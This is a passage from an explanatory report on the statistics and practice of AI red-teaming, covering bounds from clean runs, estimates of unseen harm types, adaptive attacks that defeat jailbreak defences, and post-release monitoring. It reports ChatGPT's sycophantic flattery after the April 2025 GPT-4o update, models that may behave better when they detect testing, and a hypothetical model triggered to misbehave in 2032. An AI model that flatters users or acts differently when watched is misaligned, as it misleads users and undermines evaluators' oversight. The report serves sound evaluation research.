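4. The judge would have recognised any harm that occurred.

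If all four premises hold, harm in use will be rare. More tests of the same kind help only with the second premise, although they are the easiest thing for a developer to add.

The first premise depends on what the developer counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had drawn a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive replies, and the card doesn't give the number of bad ones among the 1,640, except that they made up about half the replies to one prompt. The rate per reply could be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 1.1%. Both rates are low, so the premise holds, but anyone who wants to multiply the rate by a number of conversations needs to know whether it is per prompt or per reply.

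### How much a clean run rules out

A system with a true violation rate of p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n independent trials without a violation. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 trials with no violations, the 95% upper limit is 0.3%, and at that rate ten million uses would produce about 30,000 violations. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. If one of the 1,000 trials produces a violation, the limit rises to about 0.47%.

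Users make 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models. Lowering the upper limit on violations to one a week would take about nine billion trials without a violation, as many images as users make in three weeks. Few harms require a limit that strict, but useful help with a biological weapon might.

The rule also assumes independent trials, and red-team prompts often come in families that share a template. A system that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others too. The usual correction for families of m prompts, whose results have a correlation of ρ, is to divide the number of trials by:

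1 + (m − 1)ρ

For prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A thousand such prompts therefore provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper limit on the violation rate after a run with no violations is about 1% rather than 0.3%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies a similar discount to attacks built from the same components, counting any number of attacks with identical components as one.

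A team can also try each prompt too few times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. When the models chose the most likely word at each step, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

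Some of this increase could be judge error. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and it checks 10,000 replies to each request, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo 3, so its error rate there must have been much lower, and much of the increase is probably real.

Running each prompt ten thousand times takes a lot of compute. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that prompts with no failures so far can have very different chances of failing later. It proposes using a first round with few tries per prompt to learn which kinds tend to fail, then running many more tries on those kinds.

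### How far a clean run should change a belief

The rule of three gives an upper limit but doesn't tell a reader how much safer to think the system is. For this, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system has an unacceptable violation rate, pᵤ. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate, pₛ, which in the examples is half as high. A clean run of n independent trials has this likelihood ratio:

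Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The new odds that the system is unacceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ₀, so the test leaves the odds unchanged if Λ₀ is 1.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two possible violation rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still put the chance of the higher one at 44%. Even comparing 0.1% with a rate of zero only lowers the ratio to 0.59.

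The same clean run is strong evidence at higher rates. With 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the worse hypothesis falls from 50% to 7%. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Unacceptable rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance that a system with this rate passes 520 prompts |
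|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

For frequent harms with a clear definition, as in the first row, a safety test that finds nothing is good evidence that there is little to find. Nudity suits such a test because Adversarial Nibbler's raters largely agreed about it and automated classifiers rarely missed it. If a developer draws 3,000 varied prompts from ordinary use and an equally reliable judge finds no nudity in the resulting pictures, the rate in ordinary use is unlikely to be much above 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, the test would have found about 30 such pictures.

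Comparing two systems' failure rates takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on one system's rate. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts for each has a 23% chance of detecting the difference. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should ask for a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% rate but more than 92,000 at 0.01%. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean run can't even halve the odds when the rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks for harms that rare and look for other kinds of evidence.

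### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If the unacceptable violation rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a single violation in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by 1.54. Finding no violations divides those odds by only 1.3, so the violation is stronger evidence. If the acceptable rate stays at half the unacceptable one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is 0.133%. As the harm becomes rarer, one violation in 520 prompts comes closer to doubling the odds, while finding none barely changes them.

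Kaur adds that above the crossing point a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 at a failure rate of 1%. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results favor the better hypothesis. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also fewer than expected. The two results support opposite hypotheses, with the clean sheet as the stronger evidence, only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

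If the team can reproduce a failure, it has also shown that the system can produce the harm. No number of clean trials can rule that out. For a harm so severe that one occurrence is too many, whether the system can produce it may be the only question that matters.

### Separating safe from unsafe systems

Kaur's formula also covers skilled red teaming if its rates and trials are redefined. The rates become q₁, the chance that a procedure finds harm in an unacceptable system, and q₀, the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. A trial becomes a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a fresh start with another operator.

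If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a system is unacceptable by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match it for a harm with a 0.1% rate. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than that single one. These numbers are illustrative. A high attack success rate is a poor reason to trust a method's null results, because a method that breaks every system can't distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

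To estimate q₁, a team has to run its procedure on a model known to have the fault. It can do this for a listed harm, and researchers have done something similar by planting odd behaviours in models for auditing agents to find. Nobody can build the faulty model for an unmapped harm, so the team has to assume that a procedure that finds planted faults would also find the others. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave better than the model used to estimate q₁.

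### Harm types nobody has found yet

This arithmetic concerns how often a known kind of violation occurs. An exploratory team also wants to know how many kinds it has missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to estimate how many species they missed.

One answer dates from the Second World War, when I. J. Good and Alan Turing were working on the German Enigma cipher, according to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). Their estimate needs only the number of types that have turned up exactly once:

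chance that the next finding is a new type ≈ types seen once / total findings

Suppose a red team has sorted 400 findings into types. Twelve types occur once, six occur twice and the rest occur more often. The chance that the next finding is of a new type is about 12/400, or 3%.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives an intuitive reason why this works. A finding whose type doesn't appear among the other 399 would have been new to a team that had only those 399. This is true of 12 of the 400 findings, so roughly the same share of future findings will be new.

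The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the number of types still unseen. It uses the types seen once (f₁), the types seen twice (f₂) and the total number of findings (n):

unseen types ≥ (n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂) = 399/400 × 144/12 ≈ 12

When many types of harm have appeared once and few have appeared twice, more rare types probably remain undiscovered. As the number seen twice catches up with the number seen once, the team is running out of new types to find. The team in the example can expect only about three new types in its next hundred findings, yet at least a dozen are still missing. Each is rare among the findings but could still be severe.

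The 3% is the chance that the next finding will be a new type. If the 400 findings came from 40,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is 0.03%. The 3% is also a rough figure. For 400 independent findings at 95% confidence, the general guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of more than ten percentage points either way, though the error in practice is usually smaller than this worst case.

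### What software testers learned from the same formulas

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) introduced both estimates to software testing. In his main example, a fuzzer, a program that automatically alters inputs, fed them to an image-processing library and recorded which path each one took through the code. Each path counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of all the paths it could reach. After 24 hours the estimated share was 98%, and Böhme suggests that a tester might reasonably stop there.

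The example also shows that the estimates can change a lot as testing continues. The 12-hour figures imply about 6,370 paths in total. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. The earlier figure was supposed to be a lower bound, yet it was almost a thousand higher than the later estimate. One likely cause is that the fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that reached new paths, whereas the formulas assume independent draws. Böhme found that the errors shrink as testing goes on, but seven years later *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) was still proposing to check whether such estimates are reliable.

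The estimates also apply only to what that fuzzer could find. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that, for security, the estimate of remaining risk therefore applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the ecological approach for vulnerabilities because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and program outputs aren't statistically independent.

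Both objections are more serious for red teaming. A crash is at least a definite event, whereas two readers may disagree about whether a picture of a broken mirror and one of a monitor lizard indoors show the same type of harm. Dividing harms into finer types creates more types that occur only once, which raises both estimates. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found a similar effect in data from wearable sensors. It used Good–Turing reasoning to estimate how much of real use falls into situations with fewer than five examples in the data. Dividing a set of activities more finely, by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, raised the number of distinct situations from 14 to 78 and increased the estimated share of use in these rare situations. With a still finer division, that share was about 95%.

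Duplicates have the opposite effect, lowering the estimates of what remains unseen even though nobody has learned anything. Suppose testers on the team with 400 findings resubmit six of the twelve one-off types with a word or two changed. Six types now occur once and twelve occur twice. The estimated chance of a new type drops from 3% to 1.5%, and the lower bound on unseen types from 12 to between one and two. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused templates in much this way in 2022.

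Adaptive testers can bias the estimates in either direction. If they keep reusing a trick that works, the collection looks nearly complete. If they drop each type once they have found it, many types appear only once, which makes the collection look less complete.

Testers with similar backgrounds are the hardest problem to correct for. If nobody on the team would recognise a type of harm, it cannot appear in the findings, and neither formula counts it. The estimates only cover what more testers like these would find. A team in California could reach a Good–Turing estimate of 0.1% and still miss harms that students in Kano would recognise in an afternoon of testing.

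A second team can reveal part of this gap. If one team finds 20 types of failure, another finds 15, and only five appear on both lists, the capture-recapture method used to estimate animal populations gives a total of 20 × 15/5 = 60 types. This estimate is too low if the teams think alike and too high if they search separate areas. *ProbeLLM* (2026) compared failures from its own automated search with an equal number from existing benchmarks and found that few clusters of similar failures contained both. That suggests many failures had not been found, though the two methods also searched different areas.

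No published red-teaming exercise seems to have applied either formula to the types of harm it found. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) applies both to clusters of language-model answers. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots discoveries against the testing budget, but these discoveries are first successes on harmful goals listed in advance. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that published lists of model errors usually give a final count of types without showing how the count grew.

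One such growth curve comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 intermediate categories and 26 narrow ones. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the intermediate categories but only 81% of the narrow ones. A sample of 500 contained 95% of the narrow ones, and finding the rarest took thousands of runs. The curve has to reach 100% because the 26 narrow categories came from the same runs, so it can't show how many more a larger collection would add. It does suggest that broad categories stop changing long before narrow ones do.

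A red team could produce both estimates with almost no extra work if it kept findings that came up only once, counted near-copies as one finding and recorded who found what. The estimates would be most useful as a warning, since a high one shows that the search is unfinished, but a low one may only reflect how alike the testers were.

### Forecasting rare failures

A small test can sometimes predict failures too rare to appear in it, provided that someone has already named the harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. A query with a one-in-a-thousand chance usually looks harmless in a test, but testers can still measure that chance by sampling many replies or calculating it from the model's word probabilities.

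The riskiest queries matter most, and their risk grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

One forecasting method plots each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. The points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the scores of queries too rare to appear in the test, so 1,000 test queries can be used to estimate how high the worst query among 100,000 would score.

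In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on average behaviour. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a team that reports only "no violations" has no forecast of the worst case in a larger set of queries.

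To save time, most of these experiments measured only the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and both drew their queries from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines what happens when the sources differ. Random noise usually makes the forecasts too high, which is the safer mistake. They become too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. No forecaster can correct for this if the model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about the rare kind, which is the situation of a team with an unmapped harm.

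Angell and colleagues use fewer samples to estimate how often a model misbehaves. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then collect replies from the altered version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and the weighted average estimates how often the original would misbehave. With 500 samples, the method can measure a rate of about one in 10,000. They also found that harmless rewording of a query can change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one phrasing is weak evidence about another. However, they need examples of the misbehaviour to alter the model in this way.

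Forecasts can also change which system or attack looks worse. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts attack success over many attempts from a small number of them, and finds that the ranking of attack methods can reverse as attempts increase.

### Whether the trials resemble use

A test that finds no violations puts an upper bound on the violation rate only for prompts like those in the test. A test can almost entirely miss an area of ordinary use, as red-teaming exercises did with requests for advice.

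Kaur compared two standard benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Kaur accepts the objection that the benchmarks imitate attackers, not ordinary users. They might be close to real attacks, but nobody outside the companies can check, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

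Developers can test a model in conditions closer to ordinary use by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, which takes recent conversations without identifying details, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Reviewers then check the new replies for undesired behaviour, including kinds that nobody had listed. The new model is also less likely to notice that it is being tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common.

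For unmapped harms this is an advance, because users supply the situations and the team doesn't have to imagine them. But the conversations were with an earlier model. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, people will ask it for things that the old conversations don't contain. Outside evaluators also rarely have such data. OpenAI has tried using public chat collections as a substitute, which help but don't represent its actual traffic.

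Some failures might appear only in circumstances that no past conversation contains. In a talk summarised in *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives the extreme, hypothetical example of a model that behaves well until it works out that the year is 2032. Random testing before then would not find the failure. The example shows why Hilton hopes to estimate such risks from a model's internal workings. So far, in tests on very small models, methods that use only inputs and outputs have done better than methods that use those internal workings.

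### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. That is reasonable for many unconnected users, but not for one person who reads each refusal and adjusts the next request. Such a person may find in an afternoon an attack that would succeed once in a million random tries.

A defence that withstands a fixed set of attacks can still fail against others. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that got past 12 defences and another that got past all eight it tried. These defences were meant to stop jailbreaks or instructions hidden in the material a model reads, and they had appeared robust against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded on every request in a standard benchmark against one defence designed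 to block harmful output. The paper concludes that testing against a fixed set of attacks is not enough to call a defence robust. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier work on image classifiers.

A low violation rate on a fixed test may reflect quite well how often unskilled attackers succeed. Most people who misuse a chatbot have less skill, time and access than researchers, and a company can suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests. But some adaptive methods require no access beyond sending prompts and reading replies. An attacker can also reduce the risk of suspension by rehearsing on another system and trying only the finished attack on the real one. Once an attack works, other people can copy it without any skill, as they did with the joke prompt that Mindgard modified.

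A more useful null result comes from attackers who were free to adapt and had a stated amount of time and access. If ten independent teams each spend a week on a system and fail, a reader learns something about what a week of effort can achieve. By the rule of three, though, ten failures still leave an upper limit of about 26% on the chance that the next team succeeds. (The exact formula matters here because 3/n is a good approximation only for small rates.)

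### Whether the judge would have noticed

Judge error distorts any violation rate, but for an unmapped harm it can make the result useless as evidence in Kaur's formula. If the judge passes every instance of the harm, a harmful system and a harmless one are equally likely to record no violations, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 however many trials the team runs.

A general language model or a human reader may object to things that no rule mentions, so a test can sometimes catch harms that nobody listed. But a violation rate seldom shows whether anyone had the chance to object. In many large tests, people see only the outputs that an automated judge has flagged, and most of the unlisted harms are among the outputs it passed.

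A team can test this premise by giving a random sample of passed outputs to people who are free to object to anything. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of passed outputs with harms they would recognise. That limit is loose, since ten million uses could still produce 100,000 such outputs. But unlike the violation rate, it covers case 2 harms.

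The limit is reliable only if the readers can recognize the harms in the sample. Three hundred pictures that look fine to five colleagues in one office may include several that a reader from Cape Coast would have marked. The sample should also include whole conversations and batches of pictures from the same prompt, to catch case 3 harms.

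## Reporting exploratory results and checking them after release

Readers need to know how testers worked to judge what a low violation rate means, but many developers don't publish this. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues examined six well-known exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six found harmful behaviour, but only half of the teams published specific examples and none published its full costs. No company cancelled a release as a result. It was often hard to tell whether developers had dealt with the problems the testers found.

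### What a report should contain

Feffer and colleagues wrote a set of questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the team states which version of the model it will test, which safeguards are active and what would count as success. During the exercise, it records who the testers are, what blind spots they may share, how much time and access they have, and what instructions they received. Afterwards, it reports the costs, the results, who will fix the problems and who may read the report.

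Some of these questions, such as which specific vulnerability the exercise aims to find and how much risk of it is acceptable, assume that the team already knows the harm. Feffer and colleagues also want every report to assess success against goals set in advance. An exploratory team could report all of this truthfully and still have no place in the report for its most important result.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a single finding in a standard format that covers the system, the kind of person the tester imitated, the steps taken, the weakness and the impact. This suits unmapped harms better, because the imitated person can be an ordinary user and nobody has to pick a category from a list. But the format records very little about the search. For the test with the secretary and the boss, which looked for gender bias, the team published four pictures but no proportions,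 so readers can't tell how much bias it found.

The team does not publish rates because, it argues, red teaming is not safety benchmarking. It leaves benchmarks to other groups at Microsoft so that it can adapt its tests to each product and define new harms. For conversations with distressed users, it had to draft guidance before anyone could measure anything. The guidance contains scenarios to try, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms sorted by severity. Without it, a violation rate for these conversations would mean little. The team could still have reported how many conversations its testers held and how many seemed worrying.

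Six items matter most when the harms are unmapped:

| Item | Feffer and colleagues' question bank | Bullwinkel and colleagues' format |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions given to testers | Yes | No |
| Testers' backgrounds | Yes | No |
| Time spent | Yes | No |
| Areas that nobody tried | Not in the bank, but recommended in the paper | No |
| Findings that fitted no category | No | No separate place, though the impact can be anything |
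| How the categories changed during testing | No | No |

The report should list findings that fitted no category separately, with the tester's explanation, even if only one person reported them. It should also record changes to the categories, because readers who see only the final list will assume that the team looked for everything on it from the start, when a category added in the last week had at most a week of testing.

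Hours per person are more informative than total hours. One specialist interviewed for *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. If so, 500 hours split among 50 people should find more harms than the same hours split among five.

A plain count of safe and unsafe replies also loses information. According to Ofcom, the safety company ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates refusals from replies that are harmless only because the model didn't understand the request. A more capable model might understand the same request and comply.

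### Rewriting a 0.4% violation rate

Suppose a developer announces that its photo editor had "a 0.4% violation rate in red teaming". A more useful statement might read:

> In May, twelve testers spent 40 hours each on version 3 of the editor, with all safeguards on. Nine of them live in or near Toronto, and none is over 50. For two weeks they tried to produce six listed kinds of harmful picture, and in the third week they could try anything. They made 5,000 edits from 1,250 prompts. An automated judge flagged 20 edits (0.4%) from nine prompts, and a person confirmed each one. Three other people, who were free to object to anything, looked at a random 500 of the edits that the judge had passed. They objected to six. In four of these, a tester asked for better lighting and the editor lightened someone's skin. In the other two, a tester asked for tidier hair and the editor removed a headscarf.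 The developer has since added a seventh category, for unrequested changes to a person's appearance, which the 0.4% does not include. Nobody tested pictures of children, prompts in languages other than English and French, or more than three edits in a row. Most prompts were attempts to cause harm, so the rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will get a harmful picture.

Six objections in 500 edits is 1.2%. If that share holds for all 4,980 edits the judge passed, about 60 have problems like these, three times as many as the judge flagged. The sample is small, so the real number could plausibly be from about 20 to 130, but even 20 would double the published rate.

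The longer statement is worse publicity, but it is much more useful to a school that wants to edit class photographs. The school would learn from it that nobody tested the editor on pictures of children, and that the editor sometimes removes headscarves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning from its own testers about a problem that none of its tests covered. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

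Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff who knew the company's rules for model behaviour also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off.

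None of these testers named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either, and the harm was unmapped only because the test plan left it out. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, employees had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

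OpenAI weighed favorable measurements against a few people's impressions and went with the measurements. It finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

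The A/B test was misleading and made the update look ready for release. People often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model can get better ratings. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one cause of the problem, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the A/B test, so the same preference for flattery affected both.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge OpenAI too harshly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to work out what is off about them, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. But it could have checked their concerns without cancelling the update. In a few days, it could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, run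 those conversations on the old and new versions, and had other people compare the replies.

OpenAI has since called the release "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The sycophancy tests make this harm a case 1 problem. The promise to act on qualitative evidence is more useful against the next harm that nobody has listed, although outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it.

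### Finding harms in real conversations

OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days because it affected so many conversations. Harms that affect fewer people are easy to miss among millions of ordinary chats, and a classifier will find only the kinds it was built to detect. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that sorts conversations without preset categories. The company's language model, Claude, extracts features of each conversation, such as topic and language, and leaves out private details. The tool groups similar conversations, and Claude titles and summarizes each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Analysts normally see only the groups.

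In September 2024, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so this was a case 3 harm. Clio also showed that Anthropic's existing classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked for a translation, and sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons games. Correcting these mistakes is useful, but they concern known harms and do not add new categories.

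The *Clio* paper reports that the tool reconstructed the mix of topics in a set of artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the groups that analysts would see.

To protect privacy, Clio hides any group with too few users or conversations, since a rare topic might identify someone. A new harm that has so far affected three people would stay hidden, just as PLACES lost the harms that fewer than five comments described. Grouping by topic can also hide harms, because a flattering reply about a bad business plan would be grouped with thousands of other conversations about business plans. Analysts can group by other features, but somebody has to think of the feature first. A summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Clio*, reports that the company grouped conversations by the emotional response they drew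 from its models. Claude also does all the reading, so the tool may miss whatever Claude doesn't note.

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and has let a few outsiders use it in a pilot: research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic left out all data from its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the studies do not cover other companies' products built on Claude. Its legal and privacy staff reviewed each group's final settings. Even so, this is more access than outsiders usually get, and Anthropic believes these are the first public studies that outside researchers have run on an AI company's own usage data.

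Developers can also turn past use into tests for the next model. OpenAI does this by replaying old conversations with a new model. Anthropic has used groups of real usage instead of individual conversations. According to the same summary of the system card, 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks Claude Mythos Preview prefers drew on these groups. That test was part of an assessment of the model's welfare, but a safety team could build prompts in the same way. The team would get realistic situations without reading anyone's chats, but the prompts would lack the odd details of individual conversations, which often cause unexpected failures.

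### Reports from outsiders

People outside the company can report harms that its own staff would not recognise, but this helps only if the company responds. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to published attacks were mostly muted. They describe one exception, in which researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack 90 days before publishing their paper, but OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after the paper came out. It also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks, so anyone who checks the fix may be breaking them.

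Ofcom notes that some developers prohibit outside red teaming, and that testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even invited evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time.

Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Snap, which owns Snapchat, worked with the security company HackerOne to reward hackers who got past the safeguards on its image tools. Many of the hackers knew little about AI and succeeded through creativity and persistence. But Snap had given them a list of about a hundred kinds of picture to aim for, based on content it already banned. A hacker who got the tools to generate some other kind of offensive picture might have earned nothing.

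Incident databases collect public reports of harm and need no cooperation from the developer. Ofcom suggests that a team planning an exercise look at past incidents with similar products, which can help it list harms that another company did not foresee. The sexualised edits by Grok and the violent pictures from ChatGPT both became public through the press. However, a database can include only what somebody noticed, recognised as harm and made public. It also doesn't record the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate. A harm with no entries may be rare, or it may affect people whom journalists seldom hear from.

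### What rules and guidance require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the clearest official demand for exploration. Companies that have signed the code must include open-ended testing when they evaluate a model for a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and the chairs who led the drafting say its safety chapter concerns only the providers of the most advanced models. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. CSET considers the chapter's standards far beyond current industry practice.

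Companies have to do open-ended testing only to understand systemic risks they have already identified. They might discover a new way for a model to help with a cyberattack, but the testing would probably not cover a picture that breaks a local taboo.

Before selling a model, a company has to send the EU's AI Office a report that describes each relevant evaluation, how it scored the results, and the resources its testers had. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random samples are useful because an inspector can object to an output that the company's judge passed. But if 1% of the outputs contain an unlisted harm, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so routinely. The code's list of what to report about evaluations doesn't include areas that nobody tried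 or findings that fit no category.

The code also covers the period after release, for which it suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and talks with people the model affects. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for responsible testing, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. This improves on what outsiders had before, but the companies set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and a journalist or ordinary user who finds something by accident has no clear protection.

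Ofcom's paper, which is not formal guidance, distinguishes open-ended exercises, which look for unexpected risks, from targeted ones. But the first of its ten recommended practices is to define the harm clearly and give examples, and the second is to set a success rate above which the model counts as unsafe. An open-ended exercise can't begin with either, though both make sense once exploration has found something to define. Ofcom estimates that a first exercise on one well-defined harm, eating disorder content, takes 143 days of staff time, which shows why companies might skip the exploration.

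OWASP, a nonprofit known for its software security guides, published the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in 2026. The manual sets out eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. Reproducibility and measurability are sensible standards for a security flaw, but a team that applied them strictly to exploration would discard a harmful reply that appeared once in 200 tries, or a tester's sense that a model had become too agreeable. It would be better to record such findings as unconfirmed and try to reproduce them later.

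### Whether anyone can audit an open-ended search

An inspector can check whether a company ran 5,000 prompts, but can't easily tell whether its testers kept an open mind. If they found nothing new, they may have searched well and been unlucky, or the company may have only had two interns try the model for an afternoon. A company could meet the duty at almost no cost, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it had broken any rule.

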